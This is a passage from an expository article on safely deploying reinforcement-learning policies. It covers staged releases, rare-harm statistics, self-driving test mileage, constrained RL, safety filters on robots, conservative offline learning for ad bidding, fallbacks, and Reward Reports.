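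On one real Facebook dataset, the estimators predicted that a new policy would earn 1.5 to 1.8 times as much reward as the old system. In a live test of notifications, the RL policy matched the old system at first, then outperformed it as it retrained on its own data. The two results may come from different tasks, so they don't show how accurate the predictions were. Facebook could have shown that by publishing the predicted and measured gains for the same policy, but Gauci and colleagues report significant improvements in activity and "meaningful interactions" without giving figures.

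Horizon is several years old, but Rawat still uses it in 2026 as the template for describing production systems. The published account is strongest on how to build and screen a policy, and has much less on what should happen if the live test goes badly.

### From offline results to a limited release

Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, show that good offline results can be insufficient reason to launch a policy. They tested new ways to set minimum prices in advertising auctions. When they replayed old auctions with the best candidate, revenue rose by 47.7 percent. A cautious lower estimate was 45.8 percent, and a test on later data gave 43.9 percent. Five simpler decision procedures selected the same candidate for launch. Shekhar and Howard's procedure, which can recommend launch, online validation, holding or redesign, recommended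 online validation.

They held back mainly because the replay assumes that advertisers would bid as before. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of \$1,000 a day has been paying \$1 per ad, and the minimum rises to \$2. The replay counts the same number of ads at twice the price. But the advertiser would run out of money after half as many ads, and the platform would earn the same \$1,000. The candidates were fixed pricing rules, not learned policies. Nobody launched the chosen one, so the study doesn't show that a launch would have failed, but it does show that several favorable offline tests can share the same untested assumption.

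The usual next step is *shadow mode*. The new policy receives live data and makes decisions, which the system records but doesn't carry out. The operators of the Tennessee speed limits did this for more than two months. Shadow mode reveals slow responses, missing inputs and obviously senseless actions at no risk to anyone. But the existing policy still determines what happens next, so the test doesn't show the consequences of the new policy's decisions. For example, a policy that would gradually fill a storeroom looks fine in shadow mode because the existing policy keeps the storeroom half empty.

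Only a live release can test those consequences. Alibaba, for example, first tried its ordering policy on a tenth of its imported products. When customers or drivers affect one another, companies can use switchback experiments.

The size of a release determines which harms it can reveal. If each decision causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about

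$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean record therefore rules out only harm rates above $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. Take a system that makes a million decisions a day, and a new policy that causes harm once in 10,000 decisions:

| Release | Decisions | Harm rate a clean record would rule out | Harmful decisions to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of traffic for one day | 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 0.1 |
| 1% for one week | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 7 |
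| 10% for two weeks | 1.4 million | 1 in 470,000 | 140 |

The problem probably wouldn't show up in the first release. It would almost certainly show up in the second, which would lead to about seven harmful decisions, compared with about 100 a day in an immediate full release. This assumes that someone notices each harm promptly. A one-week release can't reveal a change in users' tastes that takes months.

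If a release goes wrong, the company can *roll back* to the incumbent, provided it has kept the old system working and decided beforehand which results will trigger the switch. Rawat recommends keeping the current controller available as a fallback and settling on an evaluation method before development begins. But a rollback doesn't undo the new policy's past actions. Goods on order still arrive, and drivers are still in the neighborhoods where the policy sent them. A company should therefore release a policy more slowly when its effects last longer, even if switching back takes only a second.

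### How many miles without a death?

The same formula shows why road tests are so slow to prove that a car is safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driving policy is safer than that, its cars would have to travel

$$\frac{3}{1.09}\times 100\ \text{million}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two it is about 578 million.

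Failing this test doesn't show that a car is dangerous, because a car much safer than human drivers could easily fail it. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would still cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and its chance of causing none would be only 22 percent. If its rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles for testers to have an even chance of showing that it is safer at all.

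The calculation also requires independent trials under representative conditions. A hundred cars passing the same roadworks provide much less information than a hundred cars passing different ones, because a single error in interpreting the shared site would affect every car there. Miles driven on quiet streets provide little evidence about safety on freeways. Developers can learn faster from events that are more common than deaths, such as injuries or hard braking, but then they have to show that these events rise and fall with deaths.

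### What retraining does to the evidence

The same policy has to drive all 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles, but a record that spans several versions of the software doesn't directly measure the safety of the latest one. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a newly trained policy every week, a week without a death rules out only rates above 75 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 70 times the human rate.

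Evidence about an old policy keeps some of its value if the new policy behaves almost identically, but the match must be very close when the harms are rare. If the two policies acted differently only once in a million miles, and half of those differences led to a death, the new policy would cause 50 extra deaths per 100 million miles. A comparison on ordinary traffic would probably not detect the difference.

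Developers can instead test the whole training process. Facebook's live comparison did this in effect, because the policy changed every day during the test. If many versions from the same process have performed well, the next one probably will too. Their performance is reasonable evidence about average results but weaker evidence about rare failures, since policies from different training runs can earn similar returns and fail differently. The evidence is also weaker when developers change the reward, the network or the kind of data. Such changes are hard to avoid. Gazi and colleagues describe RL in practice as a repeated cycle of deployment, offline analysis and redeployment, because the world in which a policy acts keeps changing.

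### Simulating rare events

Simulation can concentrate on the few moments that matter instead of the many uneventful miles between them. Suppose road data show that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck once every 100,000 miles. If the policy kills the pedestrian in at most one of 2,000 such encounters, this situation contributes at most

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{2{,}000}\times 100\ \text{million}=0.5$$

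deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this takes 6,000 simulated encounters without a death. Collecting as many on real roads would take about 600 million miles.

Developers can also make the simulator produce dangerous events more often than they really occur, then use importance sampling to correct for the higher frequency. The sampling weights are more reliable than weights calculated from a company's logs because the developers set the simulated probabilities themselves. Developers still need real data to know how common the events are outside the simulator.

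Simulated tests are also useful for policies that change often, because developers can run the same tests on each new version before releasing it. They should keep some test scenarios out of training, or a policy may improve on the tests without becoming safer elsewhere.

The result depends on how realistic the simulated pedestrians, brakes and sensors are. If the simulator underestimates braking distance, all 6,000 encounters share the error, and running 6 million would not correct it. Developers can check the simulator against real near misses and track tests of the same situation, but only for situations someone has thought to include. A learned attacker can find some of the others, as it did with the walking robots in Zurich, but finding a dangerous sequence doesn't show how often it would occur. Developers therefore still need real-world driving to measure how common the known dangers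 are and to discover dangers missing from the simulator.

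## What can keep a deployed policy within safe limits?

Tests before release can't uncover every dangerous situation, so developers also restrict what a policy can do once it is in use. They can train it under a limit on harm, check each action before it takes effect, keep it close to actions whose results are recorded in the data, or let it make only one small decision within a trusted system. They can also return control to the previous system when something goes wrong. Deployed systems usually combine several of these safeguards.

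On a real humanoid robot, a filter that checked every command cut violations of joint and motor limits by 92 percent. The remaining violations probably occurred because the filter's model of the robot was slightly inaccurate. In published tests, safeguards often reduced performance only slightly. But none of them changes the reward, so a policy can stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing.

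### A budget for harm

Constrained RL gives every decision a cost as well as a reward. For a car, the cost could be 1 when it breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. If $J_C(\pi)$ is the average total cost of a trip under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the most the designers will accept, training should solve

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Many methods do this with a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which acts as a price for each unit of cost. The policy then maximizes

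$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training raises the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ when the average cost exceeds the budget $d$ and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under budget, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty. Knox and colleagues found driving rewards whose crash penalties were far too small for any real road. A multiplier would keep raising such a penalty until crashes fell to the rate the designers chose.

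The budget covers only the average, however. Suppose a self-driving car may commit at most 0.01 violations per trip, and snow falls on 1 percent of trips. A policy that drives perfectly in dry weather and commits one violation on every snowy trip averages

$$0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01.$$

The policy meets the limit, so $\lambda$ does not rise, even though every passenger who travels in snow gets an unsafe ride. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a similar case with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy with no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten averages only 10, but each of those ten episodes has a cost of four times the budget.

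Designers can choose a stricter kind of limit. One option in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires the total cost to stay within a bound with some minimum probability. If that probability is 99 percent, the policy that fails in snow still meets the limit. A limit on the average cost of the worst 1 percent of trips would rule it out, because their average cost is 1. But a log of 1,000 trips would contain only about ten in snow, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that limits of this kind depend on credible probability estimates. A separate cost limit for snowy trips is simpler, but it requires designers to anticipate the risk of snow.

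The multiplier can also react too late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution for $\lambda$ stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the budget and then switches abruptly. The penalty therefore starts only after a violation, and even later if cost measurements are delayed. When the policy is a neural network, this kind of training doesn't guarantee even the average limit, as *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* notes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee that holds with high probability for every policy the method tries, but it limits only each policy's expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget.

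Rawat describes a constrained policy, run on part of YouTube's live traffic, that decides how strongly to compress each frame of a video while keeping the file under a target bitrate. Its developers found a Lagrange multiplier hard to tune, partly because no single value suited every video. They instead compared each attempt with the policy's own past results, first on how far it exceeded the target and then on picture quality. The policy exceeded the target on 20 percent of 3,062 test clips, compared with 64 percent for the standard controller. A small excess does little harm in a video file, but breaking a safety limit one time in five would be unacceptable for a robot working next to people.

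According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, setting the budget to zero can lead to very poor rewards, while a loose budget may not keep the system safe.

### Checking every action

A *safety filter* checks each of a policy's actions without changing the policy itself. One kind, a logical *shield*, works with a finite list of situations. Suppose a warehouse cart uses one unit of charge for each cell it crosses, and it is four cells from its charger with five units left. Moving one cell further away would do no immediate harm, but the cart would then have four units for a five-cell trip back, so the shield blocks the move. With six units, the cart could still get back, so the shield would allow it.

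Developers can work out all such cases in advance and prove that the cart never gets stranded. But the proof applies only to the simplified grid, so the cart can still run out of charge on the way back if a heavy pallet doubles its energy use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields from filters that work directly with continuous quantities such as position and speed.

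One such filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this number may shrink. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 meters from a wall. If $x$ is its distance from the wall, the barrier function is $h(x)=x-0.2$, and the filter may limit the approach speed $v$, in meters per second, to

$$v \le 2\,(x-0.2).$$

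At $x=0.5$ the limit is 0.6. If the policy outputs 1.0, the filter sends 0.6 to the motors, while an output of 0.4 passes unchanged. A robot that always moves at the limit halves its remaining distance to the 0.2-meter line about every third of a second and never crosses it.

This guarantee requires an accurate sensor and an accurate model. If the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 0.25 meters, it still reads 0.25 meters when the robot touches the wall. At that reading, the filter permits 0.1 meters per second, so the robot hits the wall at that speed.

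The rule also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If the brakes can slow the robot by at most 0.8 meters per second every second, it needs 0.625 meters to stop from 1.0 meters per second. If its sensor first detects the wall at 0.5 meters, the robot hits it at about 0.45 meters per second, even though the filter gave the right command.

Some errors have only a limited effect. If a slope adds 0.1 meters per second toward the wall, the robot settles where the filter makes it back away at the same speed. That point is $0.1/2=0.05$ meters past the line, or 0.15 meters from the wall. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound for a robot's joint speeds in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. That bound holds only if the developers know how large the disturbance can get.

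### Filters on real robots

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on a robot arm and on Unitree's H1 humanoid. At each step, the filter searches for the movement closest to the policy's command that stays within all limits on motor torque, joint speed and joint position and avoids collisions between body parts. On the humanoid, this takes about 0.35 milliseconds, less than 15 percent of the time available.

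The humanoid's policy had been trained with *CaT* (2024), a safe RL method in which breaking a limit may end the simulated attempt, so that the policy loses the reward it could still have earned. The table shows violations per second on the real robot for the policy alone and with each of two versions of the filter. One version stays close to the policy's torques, and the other stays close to the accelerations those torques should produce.

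| Limit | Policy alone | Filter based on torque | Filter based on acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Safety training had covered torque limits, but the policy still broke them about nine times a second on the robot, compared with three times a second in simulation. Safety training in a simulator therefore has a sim-to-real gap too. Nearly all of the filter's improvement also came from torque, which a simple cap on the motor commands would have kept within its limits. Joint-speed violations, which safety training had not covered, hardly changed. Each version ran for only about a minute, so the differences in that row may be due to chance.

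The filter allowed no violations in simulation, where its model was accurate. The real robot's weight differed from the manufacturer's description by more than 8 kilograms, or over 10 percent. The researchers corrected the model as well as they could and added a program that estimates unexplained forces, but its estimates lag when a foot hits the ground.

A filter may also have no command available that meets all its limits. This would happen to the robot near the wall if it had to brake harder than its motors could manage to avoid hitting it. The humanoid's filter sometimes ran into such conflicts on uneven ground in simulation. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two emergency responses, either damping the joints or letting the policy's command through with capped torque. Neither comes with a guarantee, and the robot walked for about as long as before with both.

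The filter had no rule against falling. In 200 simulated trials at an aggressive walking speed, the robot running the policy alone always broke a joint limit or hit one part of its body with another, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter, it broke no limits and lasted about 3 seconds, but every trial ended in a fall. The filter therefore protects the robot's joints but might not make a person standing next to the robot any safer.

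On the arm, the filter prevented a joint from going past its limit when the researchers changed the starting position. In ordinary use, they found no loss of precision, measured to within half a millimeter. A filter also lets developers change a limit without retraining. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) reports that adjusting limits during deployment on a six-legged robot sped up the move from simulation to hardware.

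Hardware comparisons of safe RL methods are still small. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compares filters, constrained RL and methods that start from a safe controller, but only one of its five test systems is a physical machine, a pole balanced on a cart.

### Does a filter reduce the reward?

Oh and colleagues tested two safety filters on a simulated car as it learned to reach a goal among pillars or to circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated the outcome of each action and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. It prevented every violation in all five training runs on both tasks. The other filter used a learned estimate of danger and let some violations through. Both filters had fewer violations than ordinary RL or CPO, a standard constrained RL method.

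The filtered policies earned as much reward as the others or more. On the goal task, CPO caught up only after much more training. The first filter dealt with an easy case, because a stopped car is safe. A sprinting humanoid can't stop immediately without falling, so a filter for it would need another safe way to end each movement.

Oh and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that could make failure unavoidable, doesn't reduce performance in the long run. They compare performance with that of the best policy that never fails, so a safe car may still be slower than a reckless one.

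Real filters tend to block more than they need to. A robot that can slow by 5 meters per second every second can stop from 1.0 meters per second within 10 centimeters. It could safely approach the wall at that speed from half a meter away, so the rule that cuts its speed to 0.6 meters per second only wastes time. A policy trained without the filter may also keep choosing blocked actions, which can make the machine jerk back and forth. Training with the filter helps, but the policy may then never learn to avoid danger, which would make it unsafe to run without the filter.

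### Keeping to actions the data support

Filters need a model of what causes harm, which a company that buys advertising or orders stock often lacks. It may have a large log instead. The danger is then extrapolation error, which conservative offline learning counters by deliberately lowering the value estimates of actions the log hardly covers. Conservative Q-learning, a common version, adds a penalty to the training error:

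$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The first term is close to the highest estimate for any action, and the second is the average estimate for actions the logging policy $\mu$ takes. If the usual action has an estimate of 10 and an untried one has 15, the penalty is about $5\alpha$. If training lowers the untried action's estimate to 10, the penalty falls to $0.7\alpha$, and the log contains no result for that action that would raise its estimate again.

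*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Meta's advertising bidder, which spends an advertiser's budget automatically by choosing a new bid level every minute. The team considered learning on live traffic too dangerous because even a slightly worse policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. Instead, they collected data from the existing bidder while making small random changes to its bids, typically about 5 percent. These changes lowered performance by about 0.5 percent during two weeks on a small share of traffic, and larger ones would have caused losses the company could not accept.

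The team chose the penalty weight $\alpha$ in a simulator. When the weight was too small, the policy's performance swung abruptly during training. At 1.0, the policy hardly differed from the old one. At 0.1, it improved steadily and ended more than 0.5 percent ahead. In the two live tests, the gains were 0.17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30 percent) and 0.16 percent, about a third of the simulated gain.

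A gain of 0.17 percent takes about six weeks to make up for two weeks at a loss of 0.5 percent on the same traffic. But a company collects such data on a small share of its traffic and can then use the new policy on all of it. If the share were a tenth, the gains would make up for the loss in about four days.

Korenkevych and colleagues acknowledge that the method reliably improves a policy only if the new policy stays fairly close to the old one. The method would not find a much better way of bidding that was very different from the current one.

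Another conservative method changes the old policy only where the log contains enough examples, and copies it everywhere else. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2019 test of this method in a grid with 25 positions. Every algorithm beat the old policy on average, but in the worst 1 percent of each algorithm's runs, ordinary RL did badly and versions of the conservative method were by far the most reliable. However, the method also copies the old policy's mistakes. If the old policy drives badly in snow and the log contains few examples of it, the new policy will drive just as badly in snow.

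### One small part of a trusted system

As a second safeguard, Meta used neural networks only during training, to adjust a few dozen numbers in its existing bidding formula. It then deployed the updated formula without the networks, so staff could still inspect the rule for spending advertisers' money.

Rawat finds that documented deployments generally use RL for a narrow decision like this one. YouTube's policy nominates videos for another model to rank, the dispatch policies at DiDi and Lyft supply weights for a conventional matching algorithm, and Alibaba's ordering network works inside a base-stock rule. The table adds other examples. The gains were measured differently, so they can't be compared.

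| System | What RL decides | What the existing system still does | Reported live gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video encoding | How strongly to compress each frame | The rest of the encoding | 4% lower bitrate |
| New products on Taobao | One score per product | Combines it with a predicted click rate | 18% higher sales of new products |
| Alibaba search advertising | One bidding setting per hour | Calculates each bid and runs the auctions | 13% more sales per unit of ad spending |
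| Cooling in two buildings | Target settings and which machines run | Controls the machines to meet the targets | 9% and 13% less energy |

Giving a learned policy a narrow role can put a firm limit on the damage it does. Suppose a shopping site ranks products by 0.8 times an existing score plus 0.2 times a learned score, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. If one product is 0.3 behind another on the existing score, that puts it 0.24 behind in the total. The learned score can make up at most 0.2 of that gap, so it can't reverse the order even if it is wrong.

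The limit applies to one decision at a time, and the effects of many small decisions can add up. In Alibaba's search advertising, each copy of the policy controlled a single setting for one advertiser. The policy raised sales per unit of ad spending by 35 percent for ten advertisers that bid on different keywords. When a thousand advertisers competed, the gain was only 6 percent because the copies bid against one another. The 13 percent gain in the table came after the designers also rewarded each copy for the combined results of all advertisers.

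A narrow role also limits the gains from RL, since it can't improve the parts it doesn't control. The pattern is only moderate evidence of safety, because companies rarely publish their failures.

### When should the old system take over?

The building-cooling system, BCOOLER, shows how a fallback can work. A group of value networks predicts each action's energy use and its effect on temperatures and other readings. If $\mu$ is the group's average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ the spread between the networks and $u$ the upper limit, the program accepts an action only if

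$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u.$$

Suppose cooling water must stay below 8 degrees Celsius, and the networks predict that an action will lead to 7.4 degrees, with a spread of 0.4. The program adds $\alpha$ times the spread to the prediction, so it allows the action with $\alpha=1$ (7.8 degrees) but rejects it with $\alpha=2$ (8.2 degrees). If it rejects every action, control returns to the building's old rule-based system.

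In live tests of about three months at each site, BCOOLER and the old system alternated daily. Rawat reports that BCOOLER stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the old system. A larger $\alpha$ would make mistakes rarer but would also reject more good actions and reduce the energy savings. The check also fails if all the networks make the same mistake, because the spread between them is then small.

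Handing control to a fallback can be dangerous. A controller designed for slow walking can't take over a sprinting robot, and a human driver who is given control in the middle of a skid may get it too late to recover. Developers therefore have to trigger the fallback while it can still handle the situation, and test it from the states in which the new policy is likely to leave the system. Alternating daily between the old and new systems also helps keep the old one in working order.

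Monitoring can provide earlier warnings. A company can track how often a filter changes the policy's actions, how often the fallback takes over, and how far results differ from predictions. Suppose a filter normally changes 200 of the policy's 10,000 daily actions. If the actions were independent, chance would rarely move the count below 170 or above 230. A day with 300 changes would suggest that the policy has met new conditions or that a sensor has drifted. Monitoring can't warn of harms that no sensor or record captures.

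### Why the reward still matters

In Pan and colleagues' simulation, automated cars stopped on a highway on-ramp because the reward measured average speed. A collision budget would not have prevented this, because stopped cars rarely hit anything. Nor would a barrier function, since the cars kept their distance. Conservative learning would not have ruled out stopping if the logged data had included cars that waited on the ramp. The policy's role was already narrow, since it controlled only the acceleration of some cars. A monitor that tracked average speed would have shown good performance.

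These safeguards reduce the set of available policies or actions, but training still optimizes the faulty reward within that set. If the designers limited each car's time on the ramp to 60 seconds, the policy might hold each car for 59 seconds, which is better but still not what anyone wanted. Someone must also notice the harm and measure it before the designers can set such a limit.

Limits can also be wrong. *CaT* gives the example of a rule that a legged robot must keep its body horizontal, which makes sense on flat ground but conflicts with climbing stairs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) warns that some harms occur outside the system the designers described. For example, the designers of a news recommender may treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors may start writing sensational headlines because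 the recommender favors them.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that many of RL's risks come from how designers specify the task, so checking the finished policy's behavior isn't enough. They propose that developers publish a *Reward Report* for each system and keep it up to date. The template has six parts:

1. the system and where it will operate
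2. what it optimizes, and why RL suits the task
3. whom it may affect, and how
4. technical details
5. how the developers evaluate it
6. plans for maintenance

Each report also includes a log of changes, so readers can trace how the reward or the system's behavior developed. Gilbert and colleagues wrote for trade regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups, and want such reports to become part of outside oversight in safety-critical fields.

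A Reward Report for the on-ramp policy would have had to give average speed as the goal and list the people on the ramp among those affected. A reader could then have asked what happens to those people. If a Reward Report for Waymo's cars included the reward function, outsiders could calculate what crash rate is acceptable under that function.

Preparing such reports takes time, and companies may not want to reveal commercially valuable details. A report also can't stop a bad action, and it helps only if the developers describe the reward honestly and someone reads the report critically. The published examples cover a film recommender, a game-playing program and a hypothetical policy for merging traffic. They illustrate the format but don't show whether writing a report would lead a company to change a harmful reward before release.
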